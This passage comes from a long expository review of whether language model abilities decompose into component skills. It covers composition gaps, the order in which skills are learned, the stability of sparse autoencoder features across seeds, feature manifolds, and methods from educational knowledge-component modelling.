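| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% |

In Nayak and Varshney's account, composite abilities emerge at a threshold, whereas Arora and Goyal's guarantees improve steadily as the loss falls. If a task draws on skills from several levels, Nayak and Varshney expect its accuracy to rise, level off and rise again as each level passes its own threshold.

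The theories hardly disagree about pairs of skills when the corpus is well mixed. If 10 billion tokens are divided into passages of 100 tokens, each using eight of 10,000 skills at random, an average pair of skills occurs together 56 times. The theories differ when some skills never occur together. Suppose 500 skills occur only in texts about cookery and another 500 only in texts about programming. Arora and Goyal's theory guarantees nothing about combinations across the two sets, since they belong to different clusters. Nayak and Varshney's theory implies that the model cannot make any of these combinations. It also implies, implausibly, that if each set were already fully connected, linking one cookery skill to one programming skill would make all 250,000 pairs across the two sets available at once.

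Experiments support the idea that a model must practise two skills together before it can combine them, and suggest that practising each with a shared third skill is not enough. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught each new skill as a *soft prompt*, a short block of learned numbers placed before the input of a model whose own parameters stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328. The researchers trained each new skill alongside operations the model already knew, but never alongside another new skill. The new skills combined almost perfectly with the familiar operations, with a median accuracy of 100 per cent. When an answer required two new skills, average accuracy was at most 6.4 per cent on the digit tasks. However, soft prompts are added to a finished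 model, and a network might learn to combine skills more flexibly if it acquired them in ordinary training.

It is also unclear which skills must appear together in training before a model can combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" on models that knew facts about 100,000 people. For people left out of the composed training examples, the models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday separately, but almost always failed to answer the combined question. If the list of skills contains "finding a friend" and "recalling a birthday", these skills had appeared together many times in examples about other people. The failure fits the co-occurrence theory only if the list has separate entries for each person's facts.

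Dividing skills more finely also makes links between them rarer. If French and law occur together 1,000 times in the training text, they pass a threshold of 50. If each is split into ten narrower skills, the average French-law pair occurs together only ten times and falls below the threshold, even though the text is the same.

### How the list determines the count

The claim that models combine skills they have never seen together depends on the number of possible combinations, which varies greatly with the list of skills. A list of 100 skills gives 75,287,520 combinations of five. If the 100 labels are really 50 skills with two names each, such as "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations", there are only 2,118,760, about 36 times fewer.

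If each skill has two names, 67,800,320 of the five-label combinations, or 90 per cent, name five different skills. The other 7,487,200 include at least one skill twice. A researcher who drew combinations at random and discarded those with repeats would remove about a tenth and still overestimate the number of distinct combinations by a factor of 32, because each set of five skills can be labelled in 32 ways.

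Arora and Goyal's illustration is just as sensitive to how skills are counted. If their 10,000 skills were variations on 100, there would be about 186 billion combinations of eight, not 2.5 × 10^27. The larger training set has 10 trillion tokens, or 100 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage used eight of the 100 skills at random, about 42 per cent of the combinations would have occurred in training. A model's success with an average combination would then be weak evidence that it can go beyond what it has seen. Their conclusion requires skills different enough that each new combination demands something new, and the theory can't be used to check this because it doesn't depend on which skills are on the list.

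### Predicting the composite from its parts

The simplest way to test whether an ability breaks down into component skills is to measure the model's accuracy on each skill, multiply the results, and compare the product with its accuracy on the whole task. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of multiplications right and writes 80 per cent of numbers correctly in words. If pens questions need only these two skills, and failures at one are unrelated to failures at the other, the model should answer 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 per cent, of them correctly. A score of only 55 per cent would suggest that at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

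Perhaps combining is a separate skill, such as keeping track of the product while spelling it out, and the model succeeds at it 76 per cent of the time, since 0.72 × 0.76 is about 0.55.

The component scores may also be wrong. With 100 questions on each of the three tests, the gap of 17 points is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 25 questions each, the gap is only 1.3 times its standard error. Guessing can also inflate the component scores. If both component tests offered four possible answers, a model that knows 87 per cent of the products and 73 per cent of the number words, and guesses at the rest, would score 90 and 80. Multiplying 87 per cent by 73 per cent gives an expected composite score of 64 per cent, which explains nearly half the gap. If the component tests were true or false, the expected composite score would be 48 per cent, which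 is lower than the model's 55.

Dependent failures are a less promising explanation for the gap. If the model tends to fail both skills on the same questions, it gets both right on as many as 80 per cent of all questions, which makes the gap larger. If it never fails both on the same question, it gets both right on 0.90 + 0.80 − 1, or 70 per cent. Dependence can therefore lower the prediction by only two points, if the component tests cover the same products and numbers as the pens questions. If they used easier numbers, their scores would not apply to the pens questions, which is again a measurement problem.

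Adding a skill of combining to a list of skills can account for any composite score below the prediction, because dividing the score by the prediction gives a success rate for combining that makes the numbers fit. Even a score above that of the weaker component, which should be impossible if the question needs both skills, can be explained by adding an entry for the model having memorized the answers. The combining skill is informative only if the rate estimated from one pair of skills predicts the results for others. With components at 95 and 85 per cent, a general combining rate of 76 per cent predicts a composite score of 61 per cent. If the score is 30, the researcher needs a different combining rate for this pair. A list of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs, and if each pair needs its own rate, the list does not break composite abilities down into component skills.

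### Parts and wholes in the same models

Most studies of real models avoid the problem of dependence by looking only at questions for which the model gets every part right. If getting the parts right were enough, the model would score 100 per cent on these questions.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. They measured how often a model got the composite wrong when it got both steps right separately. On four of the tasks, this rate was 72 per cent for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters and 39 per cent for the version with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at smaller sizes, with none between 70 and 405 billion.

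A single combining rate does not explain these failures. If it did, a model would do best on the composites whose steps it knew best. Across the 18 tasks, though, the share of examples for which the 3-billion-parameter model knew all the steps did not correlate with the share for which it also solved the composite.

The researchers then looked inside the model, using a method that converts the activations at each layer into the words they would predict if the computation stopped there. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers and the Spanish word later. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even when the answer was right. The method may have missed the director, but a second method of reading the activations gave similar results. If the network goes straight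 from the film to the year, identifying the director is not one of the component skills it uses, even though the question mentions the director. The model could then answer such questions well while its knowledge of directors was poor. In that case, multiplying its accuracies on the component skills would give the wrong prediction, and adding a separate skill for combining them would not correct it.

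Letting the model write down intermediate results often helps. In the experiments with soft prompts, models that failed to apply two new skills at once succeeded between 88 and 100 per cent of the time, on average, when they applied one, wrote out the result and applied the other to it. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, had smaller gaps in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, with 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. But the gap was just as large for reasoning models in *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark of realistic problems that each need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. Models solved both steps separately for 80 per cent of the problems and the whole problem for 51 per cent. All these models are more than a year old, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date, but the different results suggest that combining two looked-up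 facts and deciding what to calculate are different abilities.

With longer problems, the way a problem is divided into steps affects whether the ability to solve it appears to break down into component skills. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to divide 354 mathematics problems into steps. It tested six models on each step and on the full problem, with and without a list of the steps and their answers. On 33 to 48 per cent of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every tested step but never the whole problem, even when given all the step answers. After the researchers removed problems that a review flagged as grading errors, the range was 24 to 37 per cent. These shares do not apply to mathematics problems in general, because the researchers had chosen problems on which an earlier model solved the steps but failed the whole.

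Wang and colleagues credited a model with a step if one attempt in eight succeeded. A model that gets a step right one time in ten would pass this test 57 per cent of the time, so some of the steps credited to models may have been quite unreliable. Giving the model the answers to the steps removes this problem, but they neither tested nor revealed the final step, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that could not do the final step would therefore get the same results as one that could not combine the steps. Wang and colleagues call the failure a composition gap, but if the final step were counted as a component, the failure could also be called a missing component.

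Wang and colleagues point out that their test becomes stricter as a problem is divided into finer steps, because the model has to pass all of them. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each step would pass both steps of a two-step division 90 per cent of the time, but all the steps of an eight-step division only 66 per cent of the time. The same failure on the whole problem could therefore count as a failure to combine skills under the two-step division and as a lack of ability under the eight-step one.

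Two components that seem identical on their own can also behave differently in combination. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports that soft prompts trained next to particular partner prompts reached median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 per cent with those partners on two models. Replacing each partner with another prompt that had learned the same operation and was at least 90 per cent accurate alone reduced the medians to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent. A list of skills based on behaviour would give both partners the same entry, such as "swap neighbouring digits", although only the original works well in the pair.

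### Whether components come first

If composites are built from components, a model should learn the components earlier. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), using models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They evaluated checkpoints about every 20 billion tokens, over up to a trillion tokens of training. The tasks were 53 simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" or translating "hello" into French, and 38 composites, mostly chains of simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They propose the *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*, which is that models learn skills in a stable order that reflects which skills build on which.

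The researchers counted a task as learned when a model's accuracy first passed 80 per cent. Models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, changes to word forms and then translation. Two 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.87, although one was trained on much more code than the other. Some of the agreement comes from tasks that models never learned, because the researchers put these together at the end of each model's order. Accuracy on spelling words backwards, for example, stayed near zero in most cases.

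In 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), the composite emerged no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. If the order were random, the composite would be equally likely to come first, second or last, so the tendency for composites to emerge later is real. But it is weaker than the hypothesis, which requires every component to emerge no later than its composite.

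All three complete reversals involved giving the first letter. The simple version of the task used whole sentences, so the answer for "the cat went up the tree" was "t", while the composites used single words. A model could therefore pass the composite without being reliable on the sentences. If so, the reversals result more from how the researchers measured the component than from the order of learning.

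The order in which skills appear to be learned depends on the rule for deciding when a model has a skill. An alternative rule that counts a task as learned when accuracy reaches half of the model's eventual best reduced the average correlation between models to 0.53, and for some pairs to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues explain that a weak model whose best score is 10 per cent reaches half of it early without being able to do the task. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but a fixed threshold tends to put composites last, whatever the network is learning. Suppose two components improve together and accuracy on the composite is the product of their accuracies. When both components reach 80 per cent, the composite is at 64, and it reaches 80 only when they reach about 89. The threshold dates the composite later even though the network didn't learn it after the components. Finding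 that composites come second is therefore weak evidence that a network builds them in that order.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composites from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activations. The predictions were off by about 11 points of accuracy on average when they used both simple and composite tasks, and by 24 points when they used only simple tasks. The correlation between the shapes of the predicted and actual curves fell much less, and for two of the nine models it rose. So the simple tasks give a fair idea of when a composite will improve, but not of how good the model will be at it. One would expect this pattern if composites required some shared step that the simple tasks lack, which the researchers call a composition bottleneck. But multiplying imperfect components would also produce lower curves of a similar shape,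 so the bottleneck need not be a separate skill.

### Components that help without having a place

The components of a composite skill are known when the task is artificial. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used the kind of parity problems that Michaud had earlier used to illustrate quanta. The composite task was to compute the parity of 16 bits, and each of four subtasks was to compute the parity of a separate group of four of those bits. When the training data included the subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, but none did when trained on the composite task alone.

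The subtasks may help partly because the network can compute the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combine them in the second, which is far easier than finding 16 relevant bits among 64. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than those with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite, so the subtasks must help in some other way as well. In Minniti and colleagues' hierarchical parity, networks sometimes learned a composite before its parent. Knowing only one of the two components already reduced the loss there, whereas partial knowledge of a 16-bit parity does not. Whether a network needs the components first may thus depend on whether a partial solution reduces the loss. Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and do not claim that ordinary skills show such strong effects.

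They also tried to separate the components inside a network. They trained networks on six subtasks of three bits each and two composites, each built from three of the subtasks. The two composites had no bits in common, so any list of skills would count them as unrelated. The researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least to one composite, then trained the network briefly on that composite alone. Often the network could recover some of its performance on the other, because the two depended on many of the same neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the random seed. Further training on one composite, with a penalty that pushes a neuron's connections towards zero together, removed the network's ability to do the other. The two composites could therefore be separated, though ordinary training had not made the network separate them.

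Michaud and colleagues also looked for neurons that mattered to predicting Python code in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. They deleted either the neurons that seemed least relevant or a random selection, then retrained the model briefly on Python, and performance was about the same either way. The model does not seem to have a set of Python neurons, or at least their simple method of choosing neurons cannot find it. This rules out the simplest test of whether an ability breaks down, which would be to cut out one component and see which composites fail. Skills could still be separable, because a skill could be a pattern spread over thousands of neurons. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unknown which other skills the deletions damaged.

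## Do different methods and models find the same skills?

Michaud and colleagues found no separate set of Python neurons in Llama, but a different method might have found something else in the same network. If skills are real units, different methods should find much the same ones, but if skills are only convenient descriptions, the results could differ without anyone being wrong.

### Tests for a list of skills

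One can test an inventory by changing something that should not matter, or by checking what the inventory predicts.

| What the researcher does | What a good inventory does |
|---|---|
| Repeats the work with another random seed | Returns the same skills |
| Repeats it on another model | Returns the same skills, or skills that clearly correspond |
| Asks for more or fewer skills | Divides or merges the old skills without moving their boundaries |
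| Tries new questions | Predicts which ones the model will get right |
| Trains or removes one skill | Shows a change on tasks that need it and little change elsewhere |

A list of skills written by people passes the seed and model tests automatically, because it does not depend on any network. The tests it could fail are prediction and selective change. All five tests apply to a list extracted from a network, and the seed test then has two versions. Rerunning the method with a different seed shows how reliable the method is on one network, while retraining the network with a different seed shows whether two networks learned the same things. Most of the evidence below concerns the method's seed.

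Several inventories have already turned out to be inconsistent or partly arbitrary. Kang and colleagues found different main directions in Llama and Qwen, the factors behind test scores change with the tests, and Michaud and colleagues had to choose the number of groups, 400, themselves. Liu and colleagues did find that models learn tasks in a similar order, but they wrote the list of tasks in advance, so their result doesn't show whether an inventory derived from the models would contain those tasks.

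### Scoring agreement between two groupings

To compare two groupings, a researcher needs a score that allows for agreement by chance. The usual one is the *adjusted Rand index*, which looks at pairs of items. Take six sums, grouped in three ways:

| Sum | By operation | By carrying | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 4 | A | P | 1 |
| 21 × 3 | A | P | 1 |
| 3 × 17 | A | Q | 2 |
| 31 + 42 | B | P | 3 |
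| 38 + 47 | B | Q | 4 |
| 25 + 36 | B | Q | 4 |

Six items make 15 pairs. Grouping by operation puts six pairs together, and so does grouping by carrying. Only two pairs are together in both, 12 × 4 with 21 × 3 and 38 + 47 with 25 + 36. The index is

(pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (average number of pairs together − number expected by chance)

The number expected by chance is 6 × 6 / 15, or 2.4, so the index is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) = −0.11. Identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0, so these two groupings agree slightly less than expected by chance. They treat seven of the 15 pairs alike, or 47 per cent, but that percentage alone doesn't show that the agreement is below chance.

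Grouping by both properties gives four groups, which put two pairs together. Compared with the operation groups, the chance number is 6 × 2 / 15 = 0.8 and the index is (2 − 0.8) / (4 − 0.8) = 0.38. The score is low even though the four groups only divide the operation groups further. Both real disagreement and a difference in how finely the lists divide skills can therefore lower the index. To tell them apart, a researcher can count how many of the pairs that the finer list puts together are also together in the coarser one, which is both of them in this case.

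The four groups fit the carrying groups equally well. So two coarse lists can agree no better than chance while dividing up the same finer skills. But crossing any two groupings produces a finer list that fits both, so the fit alone doesn't show that the finer skills are real. They would have to pass some other test, such as predicting which sums a model gets wrong.

### Features as candidate skills

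The adjusted Rand index requires each item to belong to exactly one group, whereas *sparse autoencoders* allow an item to belong to several. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. For each token, it takes the activations at one point in the model, which in the smallest GPT-2 are 768 numbers, and converts them into a much longer list, perhaps 16,384 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the long list is a *feature* with its own direction in the space of activations. The autoencoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its value and adds up the results to rebuild the original 768 numbers. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt numbers while keeping few features active, either by penalizing activity or by keeping only the largest values, for example the top 64, which is 0.4 per cent of the features. Researchers then name a feature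 by reading the texts that activate it.

A skill is something a model can do, whereas a feature represents something it detects, such as text about Einstein. But if a model's computations are built from features, a definitive list of features would be a large step towards a definitive list of skills.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether such a list exists. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides further). Earlier researchers had noticed *feature splitting*, in which one feature in a small dictionary (the full set of features) becomes several in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three, including one for the letters and one for the digits. Splitting alone would just be a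 finer division of the same feature, like separating multiplication problems that need a carry from those that don't.

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by training eight on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserting features from larger ones into smaller ones. A feature had added something new if the rebuilt activations improved. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The error in the rebuilt activations fell with every doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 to 1.14, though by less each time, so the error gives no natural size at which to stop.

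The features in the larger dictionaries were not atomic either. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single feature. Since training rewards having few active features, it favours the nine combined features. A larger dictionary can therefore replace features for single properties with features for combinations, though one would expect it to divide things more finely.

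Leask and colleagues checked this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four of its 2,304 parts. The Einstein feature's parts included ones for science, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini was given just the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to choose the size of dictionary that suits the task.

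### The same network with another seed

Dictionaries of the same size could still contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The training data and its order were the same, so only the random starting parameters differed. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible.

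Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by the *cosine* of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and 30 per cent for dictionaries of 131,000 features on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

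They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia model. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. So some features must be much more reproducible than others, which an average overlap doesn't show.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The average rate of reappearance was 75 per cent. This is higher than the 42 per cent Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies used different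 models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the rebuilding directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones did. This was true even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to make up for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

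To test whether their method would impose the same features on any network, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained parameters. The share of stable features fell sharply, yet automatically written descriptions of that network's features could still score well. Reading examples, which is mainly how Michaud and colleagues checked their groups of tokens, may therefore not be enough to validate an inventory, because a group can seem to have a clear meaning even when another run would not produce it.

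Reproducibility also depends on the kind of autoencoder. In one that penalized activity, 81 per cent of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But it accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the version that kept the 64 largest values, so the researcher has to choose here between more reproducible features and a fuller description of the network.

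Training length and the definition of a match also affect the result. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counted features as matching only if their cosine was above 0.9, an angle of less than about 26 degrees. Two dictionaries that started from identical parameters but saw the data in a different order diverged until only 30 per cent of their features matched. Between seeds, the share that matched rose with training but had reached only 19.8 per cent after 200 million activations, so part of the disagreement may come from stopping early. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent, so longer training did not remove the problem in their setting.

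### Skills that form curves

Features may also fail to recur because the unit is larger than a single feature. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared in October 2025. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model trained on them has to predict where. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, which is too long. To predict the break, the model has to count characters, although its input consists only of tokens.

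In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the position in the line. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. When they averaged the activations at each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Each feature marks a stretch of this curve, so an inventory of features would list ten items even though the model is tracking one quantity.

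This curve passes the test of selective change well. When the researchers deleted the dimensions that contain it, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for a line of 42 characters with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Dictionaries of three sizes also placed the ten markers in much the same positions, an arrangement Gurnee and colleagues call "in some sense canonical". Some splitting remained, with three features covering roughly the same stretch of the line. One was active for all line widths, another mainly for long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

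The dictionaries may agree because the line has a start, which gives their features a fixed place to begin. Other curves, such as circles, have no start. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 arranges hues in a circle. Suppose one dictionary covers a circle with six features spaced 60 degrees apart, and a second run places its six features halfway between those. Every feature is then 30 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.87. The two runs agree completely at a threshold of 0.7 and not at all at 0.9, although they describe the same circle.

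Bhalla and colleagues argue that much of the instability between runs could arise this way, and that researchers should treat geometric objects such as curves and surfaces as the units. Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this, as their unstable features rarely recurred individually but together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. In an artificial test with 100 known features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues say this can cause instability but may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

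Two unrelated methods also both found line-breaking. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one of the 400 groups that Michaud and colleagues recovered from gradients consisted of line breaks in fixed-width text. The model was the smallest Pythia, which is far smaller than Claude and comes from a different developer. The match is only in the behaviour, though, because the gradients gave one group, while the features for Claude include separate sets for the position in the line, the width of the line and the distance left. A single match also doesn't show how many of the other 399 groups have a counterpart elsewhere.

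### When to split a skill

Education researchers had to decide how finely to divide skills earlier, when they built software that tutors students one knowledge component at a time. The software moves students on too soon if it treats two skills as one, and wastes their time if it treats one skill as two. In *Learning Factors Analysis*, Cen, Koedinger and Junker (2006) used students' learning curves to decide where to divide them. If a component is a single skill, errors should fall steadily with each opportunity to practise it.

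Suppose students all do the same six multiplications in the same order, and their error rates are 40, 30, 60, 20, 50 and 15 per cent. If the problems all practise one skill, errors should fall steadily, but they rise on the third and fifth problems. If those two problems need a carry and the others don't, the error rates are 40, 30, 20 and 15 per cent without a carry, and 60 and 50 per cent with one. Both sets of error rates fall, which suggests that multiplying with a carry should be a separate skill.

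The formal version predicts a student's probability *p* of answering correctly. For a problem that needs one component, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β + γT

where θ is the student's general level, β is how easy the component is, T is the number of times the student has already practised it, and γ is how much each practice helps. Experts supply a list of factors that might make some problems different, such as needing a carry. A program tries splitting the components by these factors, fits the formula again after each split, and continues from the versions that fit best.

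Splitting always improves the fit, so the program also penalizes each new parameter. One common rule is the Bayesian information criterion. Under this rule, a split that adds one component, with its own β and γ, is worthwhile only if it raises the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to all the answers by more than ln *n*, where *n* is the number of answers (6.9 for 1,000 answers). In *Automated Student Model Improvement*, Koedinger, McLaughlin and Stamper (2012) ran such a search on 11 datasets from educational software. In at least ten of them, the revised list was better than the original at predicting answers it had not been fitted to.

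How finely the method divides skills depends on the amount of data, so it does not settle on a final level of detail. If a split raises the logarithm by 0.002 per answer, 1,000 answers give a gain of 2, and the program keeps one component. With 10,000 answers the gain is 20, more than the 9.2 required, and it splits. This could mean that more data reveals finer skills that were there all along, or that a finer description will improve the fit enough to justify its added complexity whenever there is enough data.

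A split can also reflect difficulty alone. The formula gives each component a single value for ease, so two sets of problems that use the same skill at different levels of difficulty may look like two components. A better test is whether practice on one set counts as practice on the other. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' definition of a skill for language models requires that training on part of a slice of data helps with the rest.

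Applying the method to language models would be useful. It would probably merge "percentage calculation" with "percentage calculations", because keeping them apart would add parameters without improving its predictions. Training runs with different seeds could take the place of students. The obstacle is T, because tutoring software records every practice problem, but nobody knows how many times a model has practised carrying digits in trillions of tokens of text. Researchers could get around this by training a model further on examples they choose, but that would show how the model improves at a skill after its main training, which may differ from how it first acquired the skill.

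The formula also assumes that components don't interfere with one another and that practice helps every learner at the same rate. Neither assumption is safe for networks. Liu and colleagues saw one task delay another, and Baherwani and colleagues saw the same ability appear at very different times in different runs. An analysis that ignored these effects might split a skill because some runs learned it late. A version for networks would have to let the starting point vary between runs, and its splits should be tested on held-out runs.

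### Realist and pragmatic readings

A realist blames the disagreements on poor methods and holds that networks contain definite units, which better methods will converge on. The realist can cite the stable half of GPT-2's features, which recur across seeds, account for most of the features' effect and are absent from untrained networks. Those properties would be unlikely if the features were only a convention. The character-counting curve is stronger evidence, because deleting it mainly damages the one behaviour it should.

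However, convergence does not simply improve with scale. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds but larger dictionaries reduced it. Bhalla and colleagues can explain the reduction, since more features on the same curve can be placed in more ways, but this changes the claim to one about curves rather than individual features. That change is reasonable as long as the curves are tested in the same way. If two runs or two models yielded different curves, a realist who then claimed convergence on some larger object would be in the same position as a defender of quanta who explains every smooth learning curve by adding more quanta.

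On a pragmatic view, the right list of skills depends on its purpose. Paulo and Belrose describe the features of a sparse autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than the features a model truly uses. Skills that people name suit someone comparing models, such as the shopkeeper who wants her prices to be right. Someone forecasting success on new questions needs entries that predict it, and these may be levels of demand that correspond to nothing in particular inside the network. Someone changing a model needs entries that can be altered separately, such as the directions that Kang and colleagues found in Llama's activations. The effect of adding one of these directions, without any training, roughly predicted how well training on data from that direction would work, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 20 skills.

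Under the pragmatic reading, a list must still pass the test that comes with its purpose. The reading is limited in practice because people with different purposes need each other's lists. A developer who removes a dangerous ability works with units inside the network, but to show that the removal succeeded, they need a list of which behaviours the model should lose and which it should keep. Gurnee and colleagues could interpret their deletion because they had a curve in the activations and could measure a named behaviour, breaking lines.

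The two readings conflict less when applied to single entries instead of whole lists. An entry can belong on the list if it recurs across seeds, sizes and models and if changing it has selective effects, even if the rest of the list does not hold up. Tracking the length of a line partly meets this standard. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features recur when the method's seed changes, but the study did not vary the seed of GPT-2 itself, so the features may be peculiar to that one network. For complete lists, the pragmatic reading fits the evidence better, because every method here leaves the researcher to decide how many skills there are, whether by choosing the size of a dictionary, the angle at which two features count as a match, or the penalty for an extra parameter.
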